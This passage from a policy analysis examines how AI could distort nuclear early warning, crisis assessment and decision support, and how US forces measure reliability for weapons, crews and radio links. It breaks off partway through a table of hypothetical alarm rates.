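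Officers can guard against false alarms by checking two different types of sensor, a practice called dual phenomenology, but this works well only if the sensors are independent. Suppose, hypothetically, that an infrared system and a radar each report a false attack on one night in a thousand, for unrelated reasons. Both would report one on the same night only about once in a million nights. If a single AI model processes both feeds, one fault in the model can produce both false reports, and this could happen as often as the model itself fails. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Using two models would not fully solve the problem if both had learned from the same simulated attacks.

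A missed attack is harder to catch than a false alarm, because no alert prompts anyone to check. Requiring two sensors to agree makes such misses slightly more likely. If each sensor independently misses 1 per cent of real launches, requiring both to detect a launch will miss about 2 per cent. If an AI filter wrongly discarded a satellite detection, the error might go unnoticed until radar picked up the missile. By then, much of the president's short time to decide would be gone.

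AI could also catch some errors before they reach a head of state. Agahi suggests using it to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, and to monitor sensor readings for patterns that indicate faulty equipment. If such monitoring had covered the communication lines, it might have detected the June 1980 chip failure.

### Misread intentions

Detecting a launch is a different task from judging whether it is a threat. Agahi notes that the judgement requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. Dual phenomenology, the use of two sensors to confirm that a missile exists, has no equivalent for this judgement because no sensor can measure why somebody moved the missile.

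In June 2025, for example, Iran answered American air strikes by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties. A system that only classified events would have recorded an attack. A current language model could probably recognise the restraint if it also had the diplomatic messages surrounding the missile attack, but governments often share such messages with only a few officials.

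Shanahan also expects opponents to use faked audio and video of leaders, and disinformation tailored to distort the indicators that analysts watch for signs of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that frontier models are vulnerable to clever manipulation, though it grants that AI could make some decisions more rational.

The recipients of an intent assessment usually have more time than warning officers, so they can look for other sources or telephone the other government. But an error can still do damage later, because an assessment that has circulated for two weeks will affect how everyone interprets a sudden alarm, when there is no time to re-examine the assessment.

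### Missing reports and missing options

In a crisis, staff or software must sort information before it reaches leaders. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could itself overwhelm leaders with information, which would increase the need for software to sort it. Human staff already leave things out, but officers in different command posts leave out different things. If every post used software with the same ranking rule, that software could hide the same report from all of them.

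Negative findings are especially easy to lose. In both American false alarms, the most useful fact was that the other sensors showed nothing, but software that ranks items by how threatening they look could put such a report near the bottom. Hays points out that automation can also leave out people, if a system that reroutes messages around damaged links accidentally bypasses key decision-makers.

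Planning tools affect a later stage, the choice of response, because the president is unlikely to choose an option that nobody has prepared. An error might be a bad casualty estimate, a wrong prediction of how the opponent would respond, or the omission of an option to wait. The order and wording of the options also matter. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that decision support systems may undermine judgement and careful consideration because of framing effects.

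The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop of 30 specialists who placed planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses of AI. They wanted planning data to rest on verified facts rather than theory, which is difficult for a kind of war that has never happened. Commanders and lawyers have months to find an AI planning tool's mistakes in peacetime, but may have less than an hour if it generates options during a crisis. Hays worries that predictive software could suggest pre-emptive strikes faster than political leaders could vet them, and proposes interfaces that lay out trade-offs and leave time to explore diplomacy.

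### Unlabelled outputs and entangled forces

AI can affect a nuclear decision without being part of the nuclear system. Suppose a vision model counts missile launchers in a satellite image and attaches a confidence score. An analyst turns the count into a sentence, a summary shortens the sentence, and a nuclear assessment cites the summary. The assessment then includes neither the confidence score nor any sign that a machine did the counting. If two agencies repeat the count, they can appear to have confirmed it independently.

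Shanahan calls this indirect influence from adjacent systems, and warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI is shaping their picture of events. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise with officials and AI researchers in which players trusted human sources of advice more than machine sources. Most officials then had little experience with capable language models, so the distrust may have faded. Even if it persists, decision-makers can't discount a machine's output when they think a person produced it.

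Shanahan wants leaders to require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. A label alone will become less useful as AI becomes routine, because almost every report will carry one. Analysts would also need the original data and uncertainty.

Such transfers become more likely when conventional and nuclear forces share sensors and networks, an overlap analysts call entanglement. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services, relies on AI to "make sense" of incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Hays says the expanded programme focuses on conventional operations, but considers its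 tools for detecting threats and sharing information directly relevant to nuclear forces. The Pentagon therefore plans to connect the networks, but there is no public evidence that an AI output has already passed from one to the other and changed a nuclear assessment.

Because of entanglement, an American error can also reach a foreign leader. Wehsener and colleagues write that under Russian doctrine, any attack on Russia's nuclear command network could potentially justify nuclear use. If a conventional targeting tool failed to flag that a communications site also served nuclear forces, American commanders might strike the site without knowing its nuclear role. The Russian president would then face a real attack on the nuclear system, which better American warning sensors would not prevent.

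### How much of this has happened?

Shanahan raises concerns about adjacent systems, cascading errors, language models, and agents. The evidence for the last three is uneven.

A cascading error spreads from one linked system to the next. Shanahan expects even minor errors to have disproportionate effects once several AI models feed one another, and thinks the models together could behave in ways nobody programmed. Such a cascade in a nuclear crisis remains an inference, but ordinary computers have already spread errors this way. The failed chip in 1980, for example, sent false attack counts to several command posts. Hays also cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, as a warning about rushed decisions. The case is an imperfect precedent for machine error because the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly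 recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending.

Agahi cites a recent conventional strike as a demonstration of what happens when people rely on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. On 28 February 2026, during the war against Iran, an American strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US military was using AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets. The case shows that AI already supports lethal decisions in systems adjacent to nuclear command and control, but it does not establish that an AI error caused the deaths.

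Shanahan worries that staff outside the nuclear system will use language models for work that later feeds into nuclear planning. In September 2025 he judged the models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. They have become much more capable since, so their brittleness needs retesting, but undisclosed use is a problem either way. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites the announcement of GenAI.mil, a generative AI platform the Pentagon has launched. There is documentation of access to these tools, but not of their influence on any nuclear assessment.

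Agents have moved closer to military use since Shanahan wrote. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that would bring agents into conventional targeting. Such a tool could affect a nuclear crisis by speeding up conventional fighting, even if nobody connected it to nuclear forces, though this link is also an inference.

### A hypothetical crisis

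The following example is hypothetical. The United States is in a tense dispute with a nuclear-armed opponent, and neither side has decided to attack.

1. A vision model notices that twelve mobile missile launchers have left their base. The count is right, but the model labels the movement "combat dispersal" with 60 per cent confidence. The launchers are actually on an annual exercise that started two weeks early. An image analyst who knew the unit's habits could correct the label within an hour.
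2. A language model drafts the overnight intelligence summary, which states that the opponent "has dispersed mobile missiles for combat". The 60 per cent has disappeared. The editor has forty items to approve before morning, and this one reads like a fact. A rule that every judgement must keep its stated confidence would stop the error here.
3. Commanders recommend precautions, and the president approves a higher alert for some bombers. They have most of a day, enough to request a second assessment or contact the other government. Nobody does either, because the precaution seems cheap and easy to reverse.
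4. The opponent's satellites detect the bomber activity. Its leaders fear a strike against their mobile missiles, which survive by being hard to find, so they send out the remaining launchers. If they believe that American AI can track those launchers, they have even more reason to fear a first strike.
5. The vision model detects the new movement and raises its confidence to 90 per cent. Advisers tell the president that the opponent is continuing to prepare for war.

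The reaction in step 4 should have changed the assessment very little. Suppose analysts had started with a 10 per cent chance that the opponent was preparing to attack. An opponent planning an attack might respond to the American alert by sending out more launchers 90 per cent of the time, and one that was only frightened might do so 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, seeing the launchers move raises the chance of attack preparations to only about 11 per cent. But if analysts forget that the American alert could have caused the movement, they may assume that a peaceful opponent would send out launchers only 5 per cent of the time. The same observation then raises their estimate to about 67 per cent.

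The president could still question the assessment, and a launch would not be inevitable. But if sunlight on clouds then set off a false missile warning, officers who had heard for days about preparations for war would find the warning harder to dismiss.

### Does AI buy leaders time?

The argument that faster assessment leaves more time to decide is strongest for missile warning, because the missile's flight time is fixed and an opponent cannot shorten it by buying faster computers.

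Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop agreed that a longer decision window would be valuable, but others feared that AI analysis would instead encourage quicker decisions and speed up a conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that faster development of military AI will reduce the time for decisions in a crisis, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative questions what human control would mean if leaders had to rely on AI to keep up with the pace. Hays adds that faster processing may bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first report.

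The two sides of the debate are partly talking about different deadlines. During a missile attack, the missile's flight time sets the deadline, and AI could plausibly save a few minutes. In a crisis that lasts days, the deadline depends on how quickly each country expects the other to act. If one country can produce new target options in seconds, the other may feel that it cannot wait another day. AI could therefore give a leader a few more minutes after a launch and also remove two days of diplomacy before it.

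People may also slow down to check the AI. In a Taiwan crisis wargame that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. This delay is useful when there are days to spare, but harmful during a missile attack.

It remains unclear how much time AI would save overall. According to the workshop's summary, governments have not compared the time AI is assumed to save with what they could gain in other ways, such as by changing doctrine. For example, a president who planned to wait for confirmed nuclear detonations before retaliating would gain more time than any classifier could provide.

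### Is early warning a low-risk use?

Hays sorts possible uses of AI in NC3 into three illustrative tiers, according to the damage an error could do.

| Tier | Examples from Hays | Where an error could enter |
|---|---|---|
| High: potentially catastrophic or irreversible | Strikes without human authorisation; threat assessment by opaque or unverified models; crisis advice that people treat as authoritative under time pressure | Detection, intent, planning |
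| Medium: could impair decisions or add instability | Information triage in command centres; AI-assisted targeting; message routing that bypasses key people | Triage, intent, planning |
| Low: mainly support functions | Predictive maintenance; training simulators; routine checks on forces, warning sensors and communication links | Detection, if a sensor check is wrong |

The Federation of American Scientists workshop and Hays appear to disagree about early warning because they discuss different systems. The workshop's summary lists early warning among the "low-stakes nodes", but it is referring to older, rule-based software that merges data streams. Hays's low tier covers only checks on whether the warning sensors are working, and an opaque model that judges whether an attack is under way belongs in the high tier.

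Even the older software should not be called "low-stakes", because a false attack warning is just as dangerous when simple code produces it. Decades of use may only have made its failures rarer or easier to understand. The workshop itself concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and human oversight is difficult. Judging a missile warning meets the first two conditions and, because time is short, nearly meets the third.

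Some of the uses Hays considers low-risk may also be riskier than that label suggests. NORAD's officers check whether the sensors are working before they decide whether to trust a detection. If a diagnostic tool wrongly reported a radar fault, they might dismiss a real detection, and if it wrongly certified a faulty satellite as working, they might believe a false one. The same tool would pose little risk if it were used only to schedule repairs.

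Hays puts triage in the medium tier, which seems too low when the software filters what reaches the president's advisers in a fast-moving crisis, because they can't question a report they never see. Hays partly allows for such differences in circumstances by mentioning time pressure and unverified models in the high tier. A single rating for each type of software would miss these differences.

The tiers don't cover outputs from outside the nuclear system, because Hays classifies procedures within NC3. The vision model in the hypothetical crisis belongs to an ordinary intelligence programme, so a review limited to the listed uses would miss it.

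## How is reliability measured in nuclear forces today?

The United States already measures the reliability of its nuclear system in numbers. Test units estimate how often missiles work and how often crews carry out practice orders, and weapon designers must keep the chance of an accidental detonation below published limits. Nearly all the public numbers cover weapons and the handling of orders, not the warning and advice that come before an order.

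The main source is U.S. Strategic Command's *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting*, an instruction dated June 2020 and usually cited as SI 526-01. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation in California, obtained a partial copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that the methods in it may give nuclear commanders false confidence. Peter Hayes directs the institute and is a different writer from the Hays who proposed the risk tiers. (The abstract of the analysis gives the instruction the wrong title, which belongs to an older document on missile warning.)

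SI 526-01 replaced a version from 2015. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (April 2023) still referred to SI 526-01. But Hayes notes that Strategic Command may have revised it since 2020, so some of the rules may have changed.

### The chance that a weapon arrives

Planners at Strategic Command want to know how likely a weapon is to do the intended damage to its target. They multiply the probability that it arrives by the probability that it then does the damage. The formula for arrival is:

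Probability of arrival = pre-launch survivability × weapon system reliability × probability to penetrate × (1 − probability of clipping terrain)

Pre-launch survivability is the chance that the weapon survives until launch. Weapon system reliability is the chance that the warhead detonates at its designated point, ignoring enemy action. Probability to penetrate is the chance that the weapon gets through enemy defences. Strategic Command does not define the clipping term, but Hayes takes it to be the chance that terrain blocks the weapon's path, which would matter most for low-flying cruise missiles. With invented values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.01 for these four terms, the probability of arrival would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.80.

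Weapon system reliability figures come from tests. Initial tests of a new weapon produce an estimate with a stated precision. Follow-on tests check each year whether reliability has fallen by more than a set amount. Over the long term, the test weapons should form a true random sample of the deployed force. The services must also keep records that explain each failure and let a reader recalculate the results.

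### The chance that a crew carries out the order

A working missile will not launch if the order never reaches the crew or the crew mishandles it. Strategic Command therefore has a separate measure, command and control procedures reliability, which is the probability that a crew receives a valid emergency action message and does everything needed to commit its weapon within the time limit. The services report this figure so that Strategic Command can spot deficiencies and trends. It does not count towards weapon system reliability or enter the arrival formula.

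Hayes illustrates the gap with a missile whose weapon system reliability is 0.90 and whose crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it. The probability that the crew commits the weapon and the weapon works is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, though Hayes calls this the effective probability that the crew commits the weapon. Using 0.90 as the chance that an order leads to a detonation would overstate it by 13.5 percentage points.

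The multiplication also assumes that crew failures and weapon failures are unrelated. If the same damage tended to cause both, the combined figure could be as high as 0.85. If the two kinds of failure tended to happen on different occasions, it could be as low as 0.75.

Common-cause failures also matter, because several crews may depend on one radio link. If two crews each miss an order 15 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only about 2 per cent of the time. If the shared link causes every miss, both will miss it 15 per cent of the time. Scoring each crew separately would not distinguish between these cases.

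Each service chooses its own method of calculating the crew figure, subject to Strategic Command's approval. The choice can change the figure considerably. If crews succeeded in 95 of 100 tests in earlier years and 16 of 20 this year, the cumulative average would be 92.5 per cent, while the average for this year alone would be 80 per cent and would show the decline at once. Hayes doubts that anyone can combine results from different methods into a meaningful figure for the whole system.

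If feasible, every test flight should begin with a practice emergency action message and run through to weapon release. When that is impractical, the services can test the stages separately. Under Global Strike Command's instruction for land-based missiles, ground crews command half of the test missiles in a simulated launch, and airborne crews command the other half. Each missile squadron also sends its missiles a series of commands and queries once a month and scores the responses.

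The scoring rules affect what the results mean. The monthly test exempts any missile already off alert when it begins, so the success rate covers only the squadron's missiles that the unit considered ready. In simulated launches, the failure of one type of radio unit counts as "successful with anomaly" instead of a failure.

Crews must also qualify under a personnel reliability programme, which uses "reliability" in a different sense. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, describes a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of personnel records and an interview. An official then decides whether the person is trustworthy and competent enough for nuclear duties. This process certifies people without measuring their error rate, so it provides no figure to compare with an AI system's error rate.

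### Grading the radio links

Strategic Command also grades some communication links. The Airborne Launch Control System lets a crew aboard an E-6B aircraft launch land-based missiles if the underground launch centres cannot. An exercise called Giant Ball takes place at each missile base at least twice a month to check the radio links between the aircraft, the launch centres and the silos.

Connectivity of 99 per cent over a 12-month period counts as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable, with other grades in between. Ten failures in 1,000 radio checks would still earn the top grade, while 41 would earn the bottom one.

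Hayes asks what should happen to a crew's reliability score if connectivity drops from 99 to 96.5 per cent, and finds no rule for converting one into the other. A simple conversion would be wrong anyway, because the aircraft is a backup. Losing its radio link does little harm while the underground cables work, but could be decisive if an attack has already cut them.

Strategic Command redacted many of the figures an outsider would need to judge the system, including the number of tests required, the confidence levels, the drop in performance that would cause concern and the actual crew scores. Hayes infers that the published method may overstate how well command and control would work in wartime, and that this could make a president more inclined to use nuclear weapons. Anyone who forgets that the arrival formula assumes a successful order could indeed overestimate how well the system would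 work. The effect on a president is speculative, because Hayes offers no evidence that any president has seen these figures or given them weight.

### Where the measurement begins

Command and control procedures reliability covers the period from message transmission to weapon release. In that time, the crew receives and decodes the message, checks that it is valid and authentic, and enters any codes needed to unlock the weapon.

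This timeline excludes everything that leads to the message, including the satellite's detection, NORAD's assessment, the emergency conference and the president's choice. The score would therefore count a prompt launch on a false warning as a success, as the always/never rule would. The definition also covers only valid messages, so a crew that acted on a forged one would not lower the score.

The existing tests could cover only AI that operates within the measured timeline, such as software that reroutes an emergency message around a damaged relay. Testers could compare how often crews receive the message with and without that software. A model that judges whether a missile launch is real, or summarises an opponent's intentions, operates before the timeline begins, so its errors could mislead the president without changing any number in SI 526-01.

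### Limits on accidental detonation

The strictest published numerical limits are for accidents with the weapons themselves. The Department of Defense sets limits for warheads, and the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) adds limits for the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

| Event | Highest permitted probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
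| Premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime | Department of Defense |
| Premature nuclear detonation in an accident, such as a plane crash or fire, before the enabling signals | 1 in a million per accident | Department of Defense |
| Nuclear yield above that of four pounds of TNT when the conventional explosive goes off at one point | 1 in a million | Department of Defense |
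| Accidental ignition of a missile's propulsion system in normal conditions | 1 in 10 million per missile over the system's lifetime | Department of the Air Force |
| Inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-launched missile in normal conditions | 1 in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime | Department of the Air Force |

Designers meet the warhead limits mainly by isolating the parts that cause a detonation. A barrier keeps out stray electrical energy, such as lightning. Two switches called stronglinks control whether energy can pass through the barrier. One lets energy through only in response to a unique pattern of pulses that a person must enter and that the weapon cannot store. The other does so only when the weapon senses the motion expected on its way to a target. Other parts, called weaklinks, fail early in a fire or crash and leave the weapon unable to detonate.

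The Department of Defense distinguishes this kind of safety from reliability, which is the chance that a weapon works as intended. Safety depends on how the weapon behaves when something fails, so a warhead that never worked could still be very safe.

These limits concern the warhead, not the president's decision. The one-in-a-billion limit, for example, applies only before the weapon receives the enabling and arming signals it would get in a properly ordered strike. The Air Force sets no numerical limit for authorisation, the step that unlocks a weapon for use. Its safety evaluations for aircraft assume this step has already happened.

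The limits are also design requirements, not observed rates. Air Force safety officials review calculations, models and simulations before a manufacturer makes the parts, and they are not required to check that the finished parts match the design. Whether tests could ever confirm such low probabilities for AI is a separate problem.

The Department of the Air Force sets separate rules for software in *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). They cover programs that handle data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon, and software that connects to those programs. Air Force safety officials can require an independent organisation to verify the code. A planning tool that sent target data to a missile would probably fall under these rules, but a language model that drafted an intelligence summary for the president's advisers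 would not, unless it connected to the weapon software. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists have met to rewrite the manual, so what the rules cover could change.

### Certifying a warning satellite

Warning systems go through a different process. Strategic Command certifies satellite data before the main warning network relies on it. In 2008 it certified the first Space-Based Infrared System sensor in a highly elliptical orbit and its supporting ground equipment. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2008), said the certification showed that the system could provide "timely, accurate and unambiguous warning data" to national leaders.

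SpaceNews described the steps planned for a later satellite, GEO-1. Testers would first put the system through demanding scenarios. Operators would then feed its live data into their working networks for a trial period. Finally, Strategic Command would certify the system by declaring the sensor and its data "operationally proven and accepted".

Certification is therefore meant to show that a particular sensor and its ground equipment can deliver usable warnings under working conditions. Neither account gives a permitted rate of false alarms or missed launches. Certification cannot include a real nuclear attack, so the trial data come from whatever ordinary launches and other events occur.

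The Nautilus Institute also obtained a 2011 instruction on missile warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) shows that the instruction repeatedly requires "unambiguous" information. Yet the instruction also states that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but "can never" eliminate them.

The two statements are compatible if "unambiguous" means that the report is clear. In June 1980, a display clearly showed 200 incoming missiles when there were none. If the word means that a warning must leave no doubt about what is happening, no sensor can meet that standard, and Hayes thinks designing procedures around it is often misleading.

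The acceptable balance between false alarms and missed attacks depends on the purpose of the warning. Commanders in a region such as the Middle East or Korea may have only a few minutes to shelter their troops from a short-range missile, so they have accepted more false reports in return for speed, under a policy called "assured" warning. Far fewer errors are acceptable in strategic warning, which informs the president. Both kinds of warning use data from the same satellites, but an AI filter tuned for quick regional alerts could still be unsuitable for nuclear warning.

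Regional warning units classify their errors. A false report describes an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release. A missed event counts as a mission failure. Reporting one missile twice and misidentifying its type are separate categories. These categories could help judge AI, but Strategic Command redacted the ten measures it uses to evaluate regional warning, and the released material contains no error rates.

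The 2011 instruction also puts the design and procedures of the main warning network under strict central control, with boards that review changes. Strategic Command may have replaced this instruction too. If its rules still apply, the boards would have to approve an AI model added to the network, but not one that rewrote intelligence reports outside it.

### Can one number describe wartime communications?

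In 1987 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, argued that nobody could express how well the command system would perform in a nuclear war as a single probability. As Hayes recounts it, engineers can test a weapon many times and calculate how often it works. To estimate whether the command system would stay connected in a war, they would have to guess which command posts would survive, how radio waves would travel through an atmosphere disturbed by nuclear explosions, and how well equipment would withstand jamming and electrical surges. Small changes in these guesses would produce very different answers.

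Connectivity would also change from minute to minute as aircraft moved in and out of radio range, batteries ran down, and generators ran out of fuel. Some links might fail and later recover. A connectivity figure of 80 per cent would mean little without a time and a description of the attack. Carter concluded that "the overall picture remains fuzzy".

General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months. He considered the system resilient but said he could not "effectively explain" why it worked so well. His record is good evidence of how reliable the system is in peacetime, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform while an enemy was destroying radio stations.

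The precise grades for radio links show how often the links worked in tests over the past year, which anyone with the data can count. Hayes argues that Carter's reasoning directly contradicts these grades, but it does so only if a commander treats a grade of 99 per cent as a forecast for wartime.

A planner could reply that Carter rules out a single figure, but that engineers could still estimate a range for each stage of a specified attack. To take invented figures, connectivity might be 98 to 99 per cent before the first detonation, 60 to 95 per cent ten minutes later and 10 to 80 per cent after a day. Such ranges would show the uncertainty, and could still help a government choose between two radio systems if one did better under most assumptions. Peacetime tests would also remain useful, because they reveal faults that need repair regardless of how the system would perform in a war.

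This reply works for finding faults and comparing designs, but it gives a president less assurance that orders will get through, because the ranges depend on assumptions about an attack that no peacetime test can check. Hayes adds that operators would probably improvise in a war, and that realistic practice could therefore weaken the controls against unauthorised launches, which discourage improvisation.

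Carter's argument also weakens Hayes's objection that the arrival formula leaves out the reliability of command and control procedures. If no single number can describe that reliability in wartime, multiplying the formula by a peacetime score would make the result look more complete than it is. It would be more accurate to leave the score out and state plainly that the result is only the chance that the weapon arrives if the crew receives the order and carries it out.

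## What would reliability mean for AI that informs a leader's decision?

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. The US armed forces already apply that definition to missiles, crews and radio links, but only from the moment a launch order goes out. Hayes notes that AI would need measures that Strategic Command's instruction lacks, such as the algorithm's reliability and its performance under cyberattack. For software used before the order, the difficult part of applying the definition is specifying what users require. A test missile either reaches its target or misses it, but an assessment of an opponent's plans can fail in several ways, some of which leave no evidence.

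### Requirements that a tester could check

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the conditions under which it holds, and gives evidence. "The warning model is 99.9 per cent reliable" does none of these. A usable claim would be that the model misses no more than 1 in 1,000 ballistic missile launches from named regions, with one satellite out of service, according to a stated set of tests. Pan and colleagues add that the evidence may no longer apply once anyone changes the model, its instructions or the software around it.

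Software that informs a leader can fail in at least eight ways. The list below is derived from the engineering literature and the history of false alarms, and is not an official standard.

| Requirement | What a tester would measure |
|---|---|
| Few false alarms | Attacks reported per 10,000 harmless events |
| Few missed attacks | Share of real or simulated attacks that the system fails to report |
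| Calibration | Whether statements with 90 per cent confidence prove right 90 per cent of the time |
| Consistency | Whether the answer changes when someone repeats or rewords the question |
| Performance under distribution shift | How far error rates rise on data unlike the training data |
| Resistance to deception | How often a skilled team can cause an error, given a stated amount of time and access |
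| Availability in a degraded network | How often a usable answer arrives in time after links, sensors or power have failed |
| A clear signal when the evidence is insufficient | How many wrong judgements the system withholds, and how many right ones |

An AI system can be consistent without being correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes when an agent runs the same task several times. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores 0.64. An agent that fails every time scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. Inconsistency can also be useful, as when the command posts' differing missile counts exposed the fault in June 1980.

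Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston but might do badly in Germany or Russia. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, says that nuclear warning software might mistake an unfamiliar atmospheric event for missiles, or missiles for a meteor. A reliability requirement has to name the shifts that matter, such as a new type of missile or a jammed radar, because nobody can test a model against every unusual situation.

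Deception needs a separate test, because an opponent who has corrupted the training data, or learned which inputs fool the model, can choose an event that the model will get wrong. Writers disagree about whether resistance to deception is part of reliability. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) uses "unreliability" for both wrong outputs and vulnerability to cyberattack, while Saltini's 2025 brief lists the two separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measures. That is reasonable for the customer-service agents they tested, but a nuclear warning system has opponents with strong reasons to attack it. Testers should report the rate of ordinary errors alongside the results of the deception test, since a low error rate cannot make up for a system being easy to fool.

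Average availability can also mislead. A system that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and an attack on its power supply or data links could make all of those hours fall at the worst moment. An outage may also look like an attack. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013) cites an account of Cold War practice in which NORAD, during a crisis, would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive sign of attack. If an AI system replaced several displays, its crash could be interpreted the same way.

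Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system declines to judge a doubtful case and hands it to a person. That is right only up to a point, because a system that declined every hard case would never make a mistake, and a real attack would be among the hardest cases. Officers would then have to judge it with the least time left and, if they had come to depend on the software, little recent practice. The test should therefore record how early the system hands cases over as well as how often.

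### Accuracy, safety, explanation and trust

People often use "reliable" to mean accurate, safe, explainable or trusted, and a system can have any of these qualities without being reliable.

Accuracy is the share of right answers on a particular test. Suppose a warning system classifies 1,000 events a year and a real attack comes once every thousand years. A program that always reports "no attack" would be right 999,999 times in a million but useless, because it would never detect an attack.

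Safety concerns the harm that follows a failure. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well the other 99 per cent of the time. A mediocre tool whose output is always checked before anyone acts on it can be safer than a much better one whose output goes straight into automated systems.

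An explanation helps people find errors but does not prevent them. The Soviet satellite system of 1983 followed rules that engineers could state, and it still reported sunlight as missiles. For models that write out their reasoning, Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning was unsound. This standard is strict, but it suits intelligence work, where analysts reuse an argument long after they have forgotten the original question. They also warn that the written reasoning may be made up after the fact.

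Trust is the user's attitude toward the AI, and Saltini points out that too much or too little of it can distort a decision even when the AI has made no mistake. For example, officers who distrust a reliable system and ignore it gain nothing from it.

### False alarms against missed attacks

A warning model typically gives each event a score, and somebody chooses the threshold score at which it raises an alarm. A higher threshold prevents some false alarms but misses more real attacks.

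Suppose the scores for harmless events and for attacks follow bell curves of the same width, and the threshold produces one false alarm in 10,000 harmless events and misses one attack in 1,000. Raising the threshold to make false alarms ten times rarer would increase misses to about one attack in 180. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer would increase misses to about one in 50. Only better sensors or a better model can reduce both kinds of error at once, by moving the two curves further apart.

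Where to set the threshold depends on timing and on how much harm each kind of error would do, which sensor data cannot determine. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), a paper on how analysts decide when to alert a superior, balances the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one and allows for the time that response plans need.

Countries may weigh missed attacks and false alarms differently. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI, whose writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed detections. A government that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike has good reason to fear missing an attack. A government with submarines at sea can still retaliate after missing the first signs, although it may lose the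 chance to move its leaders to safety. But it cannot take back missiles launched on a false alarm, which is a reason for the United States to set a high threshold.

The number of sensors that must agree is part of the same choice. Barrett and colleagues distinguish "launch under attack", which requires evidence from both satellites and radar, from "launch on warning", which requires evidence from only one of them. Their central estimates, which rest on work from the 1980s, give American leaders about 15 minutes to decide with both kinds of sensor and 20 with one if the missiles come from silos, and about zero and three minutes if they come from a nearby submarine. The silo estimates are longer than the usual one of under ten minutes. In both scenarios, waiting for the second sensor leaves leaders with roughly three to five fewer minutes to decide.

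A false alarm also does less damage if officers clear it quickly. The supplement by Barrett and colleagues puts the average time to resolve a missile display conference at one to six minutes, most likely 3.5. If the times followed an exponential distribution with a 3.5-minute average, about 6 per cent of alarms would last longer than ten minutes. An AI that cut the average to two minutes would reduce that share to below 1 per cent, even if it prevented no false alarms. The time to clear an alarm should therefore have its own limit, and AI might help most by shortening it.

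### A thousand ambiguous events

If real attacks are rare enough, even a system with a very low error rate can produce alarms that are nearly all false. The example below uses assumed figures because the real ones are secret or unknown.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system classifies 1,000 ambiguous events a year from satellite data. The chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. The system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 events. An equally accurate radar system can classify the same events, and when both systems are in use, an alarm counts only if both raise it. The share of alarms that are true is the expected number of true alarms divided by the expected number of all alarms.

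| Arrangement | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
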